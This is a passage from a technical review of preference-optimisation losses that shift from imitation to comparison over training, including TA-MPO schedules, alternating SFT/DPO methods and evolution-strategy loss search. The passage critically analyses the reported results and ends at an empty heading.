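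**Sorting data from easy to hard** is the most awkward case to classify. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio et al., 2009) defines a curriculum as a selection and order of training examples. The gradient on any one pair is the same whenever the pair comes up, so a curriculum looks fixed if one tests a single pair. But the average gradient over the dataset changes, because hard pairs have zero weight early in training and nonzero weight later. (Ordinary shuffling keeps the average the same, since every pair is equally likely to appear at any step.) It makes sense to apply the test to the whole dataset as well, and then a curriculum counts as a change. Bengio et al. similarly treat a curriculum as a continuation method, which approaches a hard optimisation problem through a series of easier ones.

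Some methods combine several of these changes. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains on easy, medium and hard pairs in turn and replaces the reference model between stages. Any gain could come from the order, the new reference model or the combination.

### Clocks and feedback

A *clock-driven schedule* sets the change in advance, as a function of the fraction of training completed. *Feedback-driven adaptation* computes the change from the model's current behaviour, such as its margins. A clock-driven schedule for the loss always counts as a changing objective, but a feedback rule counts only if it carries something over from earlier steps, such as a running average.

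Changing the objective on a fixed schedule assumes that elapsed training predicts what the model needs. Reinforcement learning gives a good reason to believe this, because an agent that gathers its own data should explore early and use what it has learned near the end. In experiments by Jackson and colleagues, agents given longer training runs typically performed worse at first than those given shorter runs, then finished higher. This reason doesn't apply to a model trained on a fixed set of pairs, because it doesn't explore. The remaining reason to use a schedule is the hope that models go through similar stages at similar points in a run.

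Changing the length of a run can change the objective at a given step. Suppose the weight on the comparison term rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a 1,000-step run, so that it is 0.5 at step 500. If the developer extends the run to 4,000 steps and stretches the schedule to match, the weight at step 500 is only 0.125, although the model has seen just as many examples. If a run planned for 4,000 steps stops at 1,000, the weight never exceeds 0.25 and the model has mostly done imitation. Defining the schedule in steps rather than as a fraction of the run keeps the early weights the same, but the 4,000-step run then spends three quarters of its time at the final weight.

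The right timing may also depend on the task. In *Guide, Then Let Go*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in language model agents that learn by trial and error, with a smaller trained model as a teacher. The study doesn't use preference pairs, but it compares fixed schedules with feedback rules fairly directly. Its feedback rule reduces the teacher's influence as the student's success rate approaches the teacher's, and removes the teacher permanently once the student catches up. The student caught up after 52 of 150 updates on household tasks, and after 29 on each of online shopping and science experiments. The table shows the average success rate on the three tasks.

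| How the teacher's influence declines | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Feedback | 69.7% |
| Straight line to zero over 20 updates | 68.3% |
| Over 40 updates | 59.6% |
| Over 60 updates | 63.3% |
| Over 80 updates | 63.5% |
| Over 52, 29 and 29 updates, to match the feedback rule | 63.9% |

With a well-chosen length, the fixed schedule came within 1.4 points of feedback, but a bad choice lost ten points. A length of 20 updates was best on two tasks and only a point behind on the third, so the paper's emphasis on the best length differing between tasks is weaker than it sounds. Performance also dropped at 40 updates and rose again at 60, which suggests a lot of noise. The repeated evaluations all used the same trained model, so they don't capture variation between training runs. The practical advantage of feedback here is mostly that it avoided a search for the right length.

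Using feedback relies on a different assumption, that the model's behaviour shows what training would help it. This is plausible when the feedback is a success rate on the real task. A margin is much weaker evidence, because it compares the model's own probabilities for two responses, and the label that marks one as better may be wrong.

Researchers disagree on whether to raise or lower beta when margins are large. Wu and colleagues raise it when a batch has larger margins than usual, on the theory that such pairs are easy and the model may overfit them. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) computes each new beta from the previous one and lowers it when the margins get too large, so that the gradient doesn't fade. Both groups report better results than with plain DPO.

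Large negative margins are even harder to interpret, because either the model hasn't learned the pair yet, or the model is right and the label is wrong. DPO in effect treats the pair as unlearned, since it gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to the label. Wu and colleagues treat such pairs as a possible sign of labelling errors, and their method tends to filter out pairs with unusually high or low margins. Alfano and colleagues searched for a loss on noisy data, and the one they found also differs from DPO, relying on the imitation term rather than the comparison when the margin is negative.

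When the model disagrees with a label, whether the label is likely to be wrong depends on how accurate the model already is. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped, and the model's ranking mistakes are unrelated to the flips. If the model ranks 60% of pairs correctly, it disagrees with the label on 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 44% of pairs, and only 27% of those pairs have flipped labels. If it ranks 90% correctly, it disagrees on 26% of pairs, and 69% of those have flipped labels. So pushing harder on disagreements makes sense for a weak model but harms a strong one, even when the margins are identical. If the model later memorises the flipped labels, their margins turn positive and can no longer be used to identify them.

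### What a design can vary

Most of the objectives in this field fit one template:

loss = average over pairs of w · [(1 − a) · (−log π(chosen)) + a · f(beta · margin)]

The first term in the brackets is the imitation term and the second is the comparison term. For DPO, a = 1 and f(z) = −log sigma(z). A designer can change five parts of the template during training.

| What varies | Part of the template | Example | What drives it |
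|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of terms | a | SFT followed by DPO | Clock |
| Shape of the loss | f | Learned reinforcement learning losses of Jackson and colleagues | Clock |
| Strength of the reference penalty | beta | *LSC-DPO* | Feedback |
| Reference policy | The reference inside the margin | Copying the policy into it at fixed intervals | Clock for the timing, the policy for the content |
| Weights of examples | w | Choosing samples by the model's internal state, as Huang, Ban and colleagues do | Feedback |

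A design can also learn one of these parts while training the model. For example, Qu, Li and Yuan learn a function that weights each example, and they adjust this function according to a second objective.

The parts of the template are less separate than they look. The gradient of the imitation term with respect to the chosen response's log-probability has size 1, while that of DPO's comparison term has size 0.05 when beta = 0.1 and the margin is zero. Moving a from 0 to 1 therefore changes the objective by bringing in the rejected response, but it also weakens the push on the chosen response by a factor of 20, much like a drop in the learning rate. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam offset part of this drop. An experiment that credits a gain to the change of objective should therefore include a run that makes the same drop without changing the objective.

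## Shifting weight from imitation to preference comparison

On the ant, losses with an imitation term held up best when many labels were wrong, while some pure comparison losses did better when the chosen runs were often poor. Alfano and colleagues tried to get both strengths from one loss that starts as SFT and ends as SimPO. They call it Temporally-Aware Mirror Preference Optimization (TA-MPO). For a single pair, it is

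loss = (1 − a) · [−log π(chosen)] + a · [−log sigma(beta · margin − gamma)]

The first bracket is the imitation term. The second is SimPO's comparison term, with its target gamma. There is no reference policy, so the margin is log π(chosen) − log π(rejected). (The printed formula uses the log-probabilities of whole responses, whereas SimPO normally uses averages per token.)

At each update, the training program computes t, the fraction of planned steps completed, and uses it to set the weight a. It then takes a gradient step on the sum of the two weighted terms. One run replaces the usual two stages, and the program keeps only one model in memory. Alfano and colleagues tried three schedules for a, each a function of t.

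| Schedule | t = 0 | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: a = t | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic: a = t² | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Sigmoid: a = sigma(20(t − 0.75)) | 0.0000003 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.993 | 0.25 |

The sigmoid schedule is close to a sudden switch. The weight on preference comparison climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 between 64% and 86% of the way through training, so the model does almost pure SFT for well over half the run.

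The comparison term pushes much more weakly than the imitation term, so under all three schedules comparison has less influence than its weight suggests. With beta at 0.05, the value in the language-model tests, and gamma and the margin both at zero, the imitation term pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with strength 1 − a, and the comparison term with strength 0.025a. At a = 0.5, imitation pushes 40 times as hard. The two strengths are equal only at a = 0.976, which the linear schedule reaches with 2.4% of training left, the quadratic with 1.2% left and the sigmoid with 6.6% left. These figures assume that both terms treat response length in the same way. They also exaggerate imitation's influence late in training, when the model has fitted the chosen responses and the imitation gradients from different examples largely cancel.

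### Why imitation comes first

A comparison term only trains a model to make one response more probable than another. A base model, which has only been pretrained, may give both responses negligible probability, and training can then widen the gap between them without making either likely.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, encountered this problem when they divided a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference pairs. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, with budgets of up to 20,000 examples. Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, performance usually improved as the share of preference pairs grew, until that share reached 100%. DPO applied directly to a base model gave only modest gains in mathematics, but using less than a tenth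 of the budget for SFT first improved results on analytical benchmarks, such as the mathematics test GSM8K, by 15–20%.

To find out why, they read 50 of the models' answers to GSM8K problems. The base model often replied with a bare number or phrase, even when told to show its working. DPO alone produced some step-by-step answers but didn't teach the required format, while a little SFT did. They suggest that DPO penalises moving that far from the reference policy's style. Lowering beta, which weakens this penalty, helped slightly.

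TA-MPO has no reference policy, so that part of the explanation doesn't apply to it. But its language-model tests started from base models, where an initial period of imitation makes sense. How long that period should last is less clear. Raghavendra and colleagues often got their best results with three preference pairs for every SFT example, whereas the sigmoid schedule gives imitation three quarters of the total weight. The comparison is loose because they counted distinct examples, while TA-MPO uses the same pairs for both imitation and preference comparison.

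### When the chosen response becomes less probable

Imitation is also useful later in training, when a comparison loss may widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses while making the chosen response less probable. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple account of when this happens.

For each response, there is a direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises its log-probability fastest. Call the gradients that point in these directions C for the chosen response and R for the rejected one. Let p be the strength with which the loss pushes the chosen response up, and q the strength with which it pushes the rejected response down. Then, for a small step,

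change in log π(chosen) ∝ p · |C|² − q · (C·R)

change in log π(rejected) ∝ p · (C·R) − q · |R|²

Two responses to the same prompt tend to have much in common, so C and R usually point in similar directions and C·R is positive. Lowering the probability of the rejected response therefore tends to lower the probability of the chosen one too.

Suppose C has length 1, R has length 1.5 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so C·R is 1.2. In DPO, p and q are always equal. If both are 1, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and that of the rejected response by 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. The margin grows by 0.85 and the loss goes down, even though the chosen response has become less likely.

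An imitation term raises p without changing q. In this example, the chosen response stops losing probability once p reaches 1.2 times q. If p exceeds 1.875 times q, the rejected response starts gaining probability too. Chen and colleagues call the range between these limits the disentanglement band. In their experiments, DPO and IPO frequently fell below the band, so both responses lost probability. CPO, which has a constant imitation term, often went above it, so both gained probability.

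By this arithmetic, TA-MPO spends most of a run far above the band. At a = 0.5, p is 41 times q. The linear and quadratic schedules end with no imitation, so p equals q and the chosen response's probability can fall, but only in the last few steps. The sigmoid schedule stops at a = 0.993, where p is about 1.27 times q, just inside the band. This is only a possible explanation for why the sigmoid schedule might behave differently, because the lengths and the angle are made up and Alfano and colleagues didn't test it.

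Chen and colleagues also built a correction that rescales the two pushes during training to keep p/q near the middle of the band. The rescaling depends on running averages of earlier measurements, so the objective changes over training in response to feedback. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the correction raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. It did so by rescuing a run that had collapsed, as the uncorrected model scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test where guessing gives about 25%. The average changed much less for SimPO, from 36.36 to 36.37, and for CPO, from 35.9 to 36.2.

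Protecting the chosen response is only worthwhile if it deserves protection, which it doesn't in either of the egg examples.

### Three schedules on the ant

Alfano and colleagues trained 25 agents with each schedule on each version of the Three-Legged Ant data. The table gives average true reward.

| Schedule | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3577 | 2730 | 3106 | 1971 |
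| Quadratic | 3625 | 3088 | 3443 | 1988 |
| Sigmoid | 3352 | 2256 | 2725 | 1923 |

The quadratic schedule is the best of the three on all four datasets. On clean data, mixed-quality data and data with 30% of labels flipped, it comes within the margin of error of the best established fixed loss, which is SimPO in the first two cases and SFT in the third. With 10% of labels flipped, it beats the best established fixed loss, DPO with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, by about 250 points. Only LPO, the researchers' own linear loss, does better at 10%, scoring 3617, but it falls to 1569 at 30%. The schedule's consistent performance is evidence that it combines the strengths of its two parts, since none of the hand-designed fixed losses is near the top on all four datasets.

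But a fixed loss can do the same. The researchers' automated search found one that is roughly CPO with different coefficients, a constant mixture of imitation and comparison. It scores higher than the quadratic schedule on all four datasets, with 3813 against 3443 at 10% flips. The search had an advantage because it chose the coefficients using the true reward of thousands of trained agents, which would be impractical with language models. Still, the result shows that training the ant doesn't require a loss that changes over time.

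The sigmoid schedule does about as well as plain SFT. Their scores are within 130 points of each other on every dataset, and SFT is ahead on three of the four. The comparison term didn't improve the ant's performance in the last quarter of training.

### Three schedules on language models

The language-model tests used two base models, gemma-7b and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and two public preference datasets, dpo-mix-7k and capybara-7k, with roughly 7,000 pairs each. The researchers trained for four passes over the data in batches of 64, or about 440 updates. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small add-on matrices, and left the models' original weights frozen.

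They scored the results with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model (here Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) compares the trained model's answer to each prompt with GPT-4's and picks the better one. Judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval also provides a length-corrected win rate, which the table gives in brackets.

| Loss | gemma-7b, dpo-mix | gemma-7b, capybara | mistral-7b, dpo-mix |
|---|---|---|---|
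| CPO | 28.9 (21.9) | 29.2 (25.3) | 31.0 (21.7) |
| ORPO | 27.4 (21.5) | 28.2 (24.2) | 28.0 (21.1) |
| DPO | 30.7 (31.0) | 37.9 (32.8) | 32.8 (29.5) |
| SimPO | 32.5 (25.8) | 27.3 (23.6) | 28.1 (22.6) |
| TA-MPO, linear | 31.5 (25.0) | 34.2 (30.0) | 39.6 (30.4) |
| TA-MPO, quadratic | 27.8 (23.2) | 33.4 (29.6) | 36.6 (27.7) |
| TA-MPO, sigmoid | 35.4 (29.1) | 39.4 (33.8) | 41.6 (30.6) |

The sigmoid schedule has the highest plain win rate in every column, beating the best of the four older losses by 2.9, 1.5 and 8.8 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 2.4, treating them as independent. Only the 8.8-point lead on Mistral is clearly larger than that.

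Correcting for length cuts the lead over DPO on Mistral from 8.8 points to 1.1, which suggests that much of the lead came from longer answers. The corrected lead on capybara is 1.0, and DPO is ahead by 1.9 on gemma with dpo-mix. The reported errors on the corrected rates are 0.3 or less. But a standard error of 1.7 points is what one would expect from scoring a single model on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, since √(0.35 × 0.65 / 805) is 0.017. The errors therefore don't seem to include variation from retraining the model.

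The result is much stronger against CPO and ORPO. The sigmoid schedule beats both by at least 6.5 points on plain win rate and at least 7 after the length correction, with the same learning rate and number of passes.

The ranking of the schedules is evidence against the idea that the ant predicts what will work on language models. The quadratic schedule is the best of the three on the ant but the worst here in all three columns, and the sigmoid schedule goes from worst on the ant to best here. Choosing the schedule that did best on the ant would have given a score of 27.8 on the first test, below CPO, DPO and SimPO.

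(The order on language models does match the share of training in which comparison pushes harder than imitation, at 6.6%, 2.4% and 1.2% for sigmoid, linear and quadratic. With three schedules, that could easily be a coincidence.)

These tests also leave out the problem that motivated the schedule. Alfano and colleagues didn't flip labels or add poor responses in the two language datasets, so the win rates don't measure whether TA-MPO makes language models more robust to either.

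### Does the timing cause the gain?

To test whether the schedule matters apart from the losses it combines, Alfano and colleagues trained gemma-7b on the plain sum of the SFT and SimPO losses, with gamma = 1. They conclude that "temporal awareness" contributes to performance, because TA-MPO scores higher than the sum, but only one schedule does so.

| Loss on gemma-7b | Average weight on comparison | dpo-mix | capybara |
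|---|---|---|---|
| Static sum | 0.50 | 30.3 (26.6) | 35.1 (28.3) |
| Linear | 0.50 | 31.5 (25.0) | 34.2 (30.0) |
| Quadratic | 0.33 | 27.8 (23.2) | 33.4 (29.6) |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 35.4 (29.1) | 39.4 (33.8) |

The static sum equals twice a half-and-half mixture, and adaptive optimisers largely cancel a constant factor like that. The sum is therefore close to an ideal control for the linear schedule, because both have the same average mix, but the sum keeps it constant while the schedule moves it fully from imitation to preference comparison. Averaged over the two datasets, the win rate is 32.7% for the static sum and 32.9% for the linear schedule, so moving the weight made no visible difference, at least here.

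The sigmoid schedule beats the static sum by 5.1 and 4.3 points, roughly two standard errors each time. This is the paper's best evidence that timing matters, but the sigmoid schedule also puts half as much total weight on comparison. A run with a constant weight of a = 0.25 would show whether the mixture or the timing matters, and Alfano and colleagues don't report one. The quadratic schedule's average weight lies between those of the other two, yet it scores lowest, so a larger share of imitation probably doesn't fully explain the sigmoid schedule's advantage.

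Small changes to the comparison term matter about as much as the schedule. CPO is also a static sum of SFT and a comparison term, which differs from SimPO's only in gamma and the treatment of length. On capybara, CPO scores 29.2 and the static sum with SimPO scores 35.1. This 5.9-point gap is wider than the gap between the SimPO sum and the sigmoid schedule.

The sigmoid schedule and the SimPO baseline differ in learning rate as well as in how gradually the objective changes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of gradual change. The baseline had three passes of SFT followed by one of SimPO, so it switched at 75% of training, which is also the midpoint of the sigmoid schedule. The sigmoid schedule beats it by 2.9, 12.1 and 13.5 points. But TA-MPO used a learning rate of 5e-5 throughout, 100 times the 5e-7 used in the preference stage of the DPO and SimPO baselines. Rates that low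 are common when developers train all of a model's weights, and LoRA generally needs higher ones.

The low learning rate can't explain everything, since DPO used it too and reached 37.9 on capybara. SimPO's beta may be part of the problem. Alfano and colleagues set it to 0.05, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5, and Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried 2 and 10 in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. If the chosen response's log-probability is 0.1 higher per token, a beta of 0.05 scales this to 0.005, so the loss barely distinguishes a pair the model has learned from one it hasn't. Raising gamma from 0 to 10 increased SimPO's win rate on dpo-mix from 30.5 to 33.6, but on capybara it stayed between 27.0 and 28.0 at every setting. A fairer test would switch abruptly from SFT to a well-tuned SimPO without lowering the learning rate.

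The ant experiments may already include such a comparison, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of how SimPO was trained. The description of the set-up lists it among the losses that ran for two passes after ten passes of SFT, while the discussion of the results says it had no SFT step. If the set-up description is right, SimPO on the ant is an abrupt switch, and its score of −3828 with 30% flips, against 1923 or more for the schedules, would be a striking argument for keeping some imitation during the changeover. SimPO would also have spent no longer on preference comparison than DPO did, so longer exposure couldn't explain its collapse. If the discussion is right, SimPO had no imitation phase, and its score isn't evidence about the timing of the changeover.

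Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, varied when training switched from SFT to DPO. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. Switching after three passes over the data gave 89.8% accuracy, and switching after nine gave 90.1%. SFT alone reached 89.9% and DPO alone 89.5%. With one run per setting, these differences mean little. The task is also poorly suited to revealing differences, because the chosen response is the correct label and the rejected one is the wrong label, so SFT and DPO provide nearly the same training signal.

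### Keeping both terms throughout

The simplest alternative to a schedule is to add an imitation term with a constant coefficient. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, it added the term to DPO with a coefficient of 0.2. CPO uses a coefficient of 1. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) also use 1 in *GroupDPO*, which compares groups of up to eight good and eight bad responses to the same prompt. They report that the imitation term is critical for performance and for preventing training from collapsing.

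Yuan and colleagues found much less benefit. They added the term to DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been through SFT, and tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The best coefficient, 0.03, raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 24.3% to 26.1% but left the plain win rate at 21.9%. The share of pairs in which the chosen response was more probable than the rejected one rose from 55.9% to 56.3%. The win-rate gain is probably overstated, because they chose the coefficient by its score on the same benchmark. Their own method, which changes how DPO uses the reference policy, reached a length-corrected win rate of 28.8% and a plain win rate of 28.5%.

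The imitation coefficients 0.03, 0.2 and 1 aren't comparable across losses, so a larger coefficient doesn't necessarily mean more imitation. Leng and colleagues use a beta of 5 in some experiments, so for a single pair with a margin of zero, their comparison term has a strength of 2.5, and a coefficient of 1 makes imitation 0.4 times as strong as comparison. In the static sum of Alfano and colleagues, with a beta of 0.05 and gamma at zero, the same coefficient makes imitation 40 times as strong.

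Response length also makes the coefficients harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues stopped at 0.5 because the two terms then had about the same value at the start of training. DPO's loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, so their SFT loss was near 1.4 before weighting, which is normal for a per-token average but far too low for a whole response. If their DPO term sums log-probabilities over the response, as is usual, a coefficient of 0.03 leaves very little imitation. In that case, equal loss values were also a poor guide to equal influence, which depends on the gradients.

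### Alternating between the two losses

A developer can also switch back and forth between the losses. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to do this. Both use separate datasets for the two losses, so the developer doesn't have to train the model to imitate the chosen responses from preference pairs. That would be an advantage with mixed-quality data if the developer had a smaller set of good answers to imitate.

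Their first method, ALRIGHT, tosses a biased coin at every step. With probability λ it makes a DPO update, and otherwise an SFT update. Its average gradient is therefore

λ · (DPO gradient) + (1 − λ) · (SFT gradient)

which is the gradient of a constant mixture. The odds don't depend on the step number or on earlier tosses, so ALRIGHT has a fixed objective, even though consecutive updates follow different losses. The point of alternating is cost, because each update needs to process only one kind of data.

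The second method, MAXRIGHT, measures how far each loss is above the lowest value it can reach, multiplies the gap by λ for DPO and 1 − λ for SFT, and updates on the loss with the larger result. Fernando and colleagues estimate the lowest values beforehand by training on each loss alone. This rule is also fixed, since the current weights and data determine the choice. A version that needs less compute measures both gaps only every so many steps and relies on old values in between. Its choices therefore depend partly on earlier measurements, so its objective does change over training.

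Fernando and colleagues prove that DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the order in TA-MPO, can fail to reach a good compromise between the two losses. They treat the model as a softmax over fixed features. For some datasets, the weighted sum of the losses stays a constant distance above its minimum however long each stage lasts, because the second stage undoes the first. For ALRIGHT, the distance shrinks at least as fast as log(T)/√T, where T is the number of steps. Going from 10,000 steps to a million reduces that bound by a factor of about 7.

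The theorem is less damaging to schedules than it sounds, because its measure of success is the sum of the two losses, which favours methods that minimise that sum directly. TA-MPO is designed to give up imitation at the end of training, and a low imitation loss isn't desirable if the chosen responses are poor.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B, with dialogues from HH-RLHF for DPO and GPT-4's answers to general instructions for SFT. GPT-4 Turbo judged how often the trained model's responses beat those in the HH-RLHF test set. The emphasis on DPO increases across the three columns, and the two-stage runs split their training time between SFT and DPO to match.

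| Method | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Constant mixture | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

Keeping both losses active beats separate stages by at least 18 points in every column. The three methods that do so differ only slightly, and which one scores higher depends on λ. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all four methods score between 72% and 76%. The constant mixture takes up to 58% longer to train than two stages, while alternation adds almost no training time.

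A developer who wants more than SFT followed by DPO can get a large improvement in this setting by using a fixed mixture of the two objectives or by alternating between them at random. Fernando and colleagues didn't try a gradual shift, and Alfano and colleagues didn't try alternation, so nobody has compared the two approaches directly. Using the measured losses to choose the next objective had no clear benefit over choosing at random in the Llama results. It did help on Pythia-1B, a smaller model, where MAXRIGHT came closest to minimising both losses at once, but it needed frequent measurements. When the researchers checked both losses at every step, the model stayed near the intended balance but training was slow, and when they checked only every 1,000 steps, the model swung back and forth between the two objectives.

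## Objectives learned by evolutionary search

Alfano and colleagues picked the three TA-MPO schedules by hand, and the one that did best on the ant did worst on language models. A computer can instead search for the loss, including how it should change during training. Researchers write a formula with many adjustable numbers, train agents with different settings of those numbers, and move towards the settings that produce better agents.

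Jackson and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning, using two existing methods for learning a loss. Their grid-world loss with the two time inputs came from Learned Policy Gradient, in which a small recurrent network takes an agent's recent steps as input and outputs targets for the next update. The other method, Learned Policy Optimisation (unrelated to the linear loss LPO), learns the penalty that keeps each new policy close to the last one. To make this penalty depend on time, they multiplied each existing input by n/N, the fraction of training completed, and supplied the products as extra inputs. They used products rather than n/N itself because the penalty has to be zero when the policy hasn't changed, and the products are zero whenever the existing inputs are.

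The time inputs improved both methods. On one grid-world task with rare rewards, Learned Policy Gradient with the time inputs reached its best performance in an eighth of the steps the original needed. Jackson and colleagues developed the time-aware penalty on one simplified Atari game, Space Invaders. It then outperformed both the version without the time inputs and PPO on a wide range of other games and simulated robots. They ran only three seeds per task. The lead over PPO often appeared only near the end of training, which suggests PPO had settled on a strategy too early.

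Jackson and colleagues also plotted the gradient of the learned penalty at the start, middle and end of a run. At the start, it keeps raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, however far that probability has already risen. It also pushes the probability of worse-than-expected actions back up if it has fallen a long way. By the end, the pattern has reversed, and the loss restrains the probability of better-than-expected actions and lowers that of worse-than-expected ones without limit. The average push on all the actions the agent tries also goes from positive to negative, so behaviour is varied early on and becomes more predictable. They describe this as a switch from optimism to pessimism.

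### Why the search has to run to the end

Improving a loss requires knowing how a small change in its parameters would affect the fully trained agent. Each training step is a formula, so one way to calculate this effect, in principle, is to apply the chain rule through every step. The result is called a meta-gradient. But this requires keeping the intermediate results of all those steps in memory, and a small change early in training can have chaotic effects later. Researchers therefore usually truncate the calculation after a few steps and judge the loss by the agent's performance at that point.

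Truncated search, which scores a loss after only a few updates, favours losses that work quickly. Suppose one loss makes an agent explore for 1,000 updates and then master the task, while another makes it settle immediately for a mediocre strategy. After five updates the second agent scores higher, so the search selects the wrong loss. The search also does not measure the later gains from a schedule that sacrifices early performance for a better final result.

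Evolution strategies avoid the chain rule altogether. They nudge the loss's numbers in random directions, train an agent to the end with each nudged version, and compare the final scores:

estimated gradient = average of ε · [F(ζ + σε) − F(ζ − σε)] / (2σ)

Here ζ stands for the loss's parameters, ε is a random direction, σ is the step size and F is the trained agent's final score. Suppose the loss has one parameter, ζ = 1, with σ = 0.03 and ε = 1. If the agent trained with ζ = 1.03 scores 3,020 and the agent trained with ζ = 0.97 scores 2,990, the estimated gradient is (3,020 − 2,990)/(2 × 0.03) = 500, so the search raises ζ. Memory use doesn't grow with the length of the training run, but each estimate takes many complete runs.

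Jackson and colleagues trained the time-aware version of Learned Policy Gradient with both evolution strategies and meta-gradients. The loss learned with evolution strategies produced better agents at every run length. The size of the updates from the meta-gradient loss varied with n/N, but it followed almost the same schedule for short and long runs. The short-sightedness of meta-gradients is a plausible reason, but meta-gradients can also be unstable, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two problems.

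### Searching for a preference loss

Alfano and colleagues used evolution strategies to find preference losses for the ant and the Hopper. In the one-stage version of their search, every candidate fits one template, which training maximises:

I(π(chosen)) + lambda · G(H(π(chosen)) − H(π(rejected)))

I is the imitation function. H is an inner function applied to each run's probability. It corresponds to a mirror map, which is a way of measuring distance between policies. G is an outer function applied to the difference between the H values. If I is the logarithm, H is the log-odds and G(z) = log sigma(z), the template gives ORPO.

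A small neural network represents each function the search learns. Its single layer has 126 units, split evenly among nine simple non-decreasing shapes, such as a straight line, a cube, a logarithm and an exponential. Because the network's weights can't be negative, each learned function is also non-decreasing. This rules out losses that reward lowering the probability of the chosen run or raising that of the rejected run. Separate logarithm and log-odds terms make it easy for the search to recover DPO and ORPO.

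One generation of the search has four steps:

1. Draw 128 random directions and nudge the networks' weights both ways along each, which gives 256 slightly different losses.
2. Train one agent with each loss on the preference pairs.
3. Run each agent 100 times in the simulator and average its true reward.
4. Estimate the gradient from the 256 averages and update the weights.

The search took 128 generations on the Hopper and 256 on the ant. A single learned loss for the ant therefore required 65,536 complete training runs and over 6 million scored test runs. Each agent learned from only 1,280 preference pairs, but the search that produced its loss used far more information about the true reward. Alfano and colleagues also used some of this information to tune the coefficients of the hand-designed losses, but far less.

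### Giving the preference loss a clock

The first version of *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization* (November 2024) included learned losses that change over training. Alfano and colleagues gave the networks a second input alongside x, equal to x · n/N, where n is the number of the current pass over the data and N is the total number of passes. Jackson and colleagues used the same technique for the learned penalty. Because n counts whole passes, the loss stays constant within a pass and changes between passes. The published experiments used 12 passes, so each run had at most 12 different losses.

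The second input also limits how the gradient can change during training. If a unit has weight w on x and weight u on x · n/N, it receives

w · x + u · x · n/N = (w + u · n/N) · x

so the clock simply stretches its input. With w = 1 and u = 3, the unit receives roughly x at the start and 4x at the end. A straight-line unit then pushes four times as hard by the end. A logarithmic unit pushes exactly as hard as before, because log(4x) = log 4 + log x and the constant log 4 has no gradient. A unit that levels off for large inputs gets steeper near zero but levels off sooner, so its push on some runs weakens.

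If the weights on the second input can't be negative either, the clock can strengthen many parts of the loss but has few ways to weaken them. In particular, it can't fade out a plain logarithmic imitation term, as TA-MPO does. A shift from imitation to comparison would have to come mainly from a growing comparison term. (Constant offsets inside the units would allow some exceptions.)

The table compares ORPO with the best losses that the search found with and without the clock. It shows average true reward.

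| Dataset | ORPO | Learned, fixed | Learned, with clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed quality | 975 | 1099 | 2032 |
| Ant, clean | 3277 | 3473 | 3903 |
| Ant, mixed quality | 2425 | 3485 | 3251 |

The Hopper result looks like strong evidence for changing the objective during training. Half the runs in that dataset come from an agent that scores 900, and agents trained with the fixed learned loss do little better than that. When the learned loss changes over training, the trained agents nearly match the expert's score of 2100.

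But the fixed loss in this row, which scored 1099, is a poor benchmark. Alfano and colleagues also tested a fixed loss that they had found on the mixed-quality ant, and it scored 1735 on the mixed-quality Hopper. The search on the Hopper, which ran for half as many generations, had therefore missed better fixed losses. In the published version, plain IPO scores 1606 on the same kind of data. The time-dependent loss scored 2032, so its advantage over a good fixed loss is closer to 300 points than to 933, and perhaps less.

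Adding the clock raises the agents' score by 430 points on the clean ant data, matching the target agent's 3900, but lowers it by 234 points on the mixed-quality ant data. The search could have ignored the clock by setting every weight on it to zero, so a perfect search would always do at least as well with the clock as without it. The lower score therefore shows that the search is imperfect and that extra inputs can make a good loss harder to find, not that a changing loss is inherently worse on mixed-quality data.

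The same problem affects the two gains. Averaging over many agents shows how much agents trained with one loss differ, but not how much repeating the whole search would change the outcome. Jackson and colleagues repeated their search for Learned Policy Gradient five times. The preference experiments give one learned loss per setting, so some of the differences between columns may be due to chance variation between searches.

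### Fixed losses catch up

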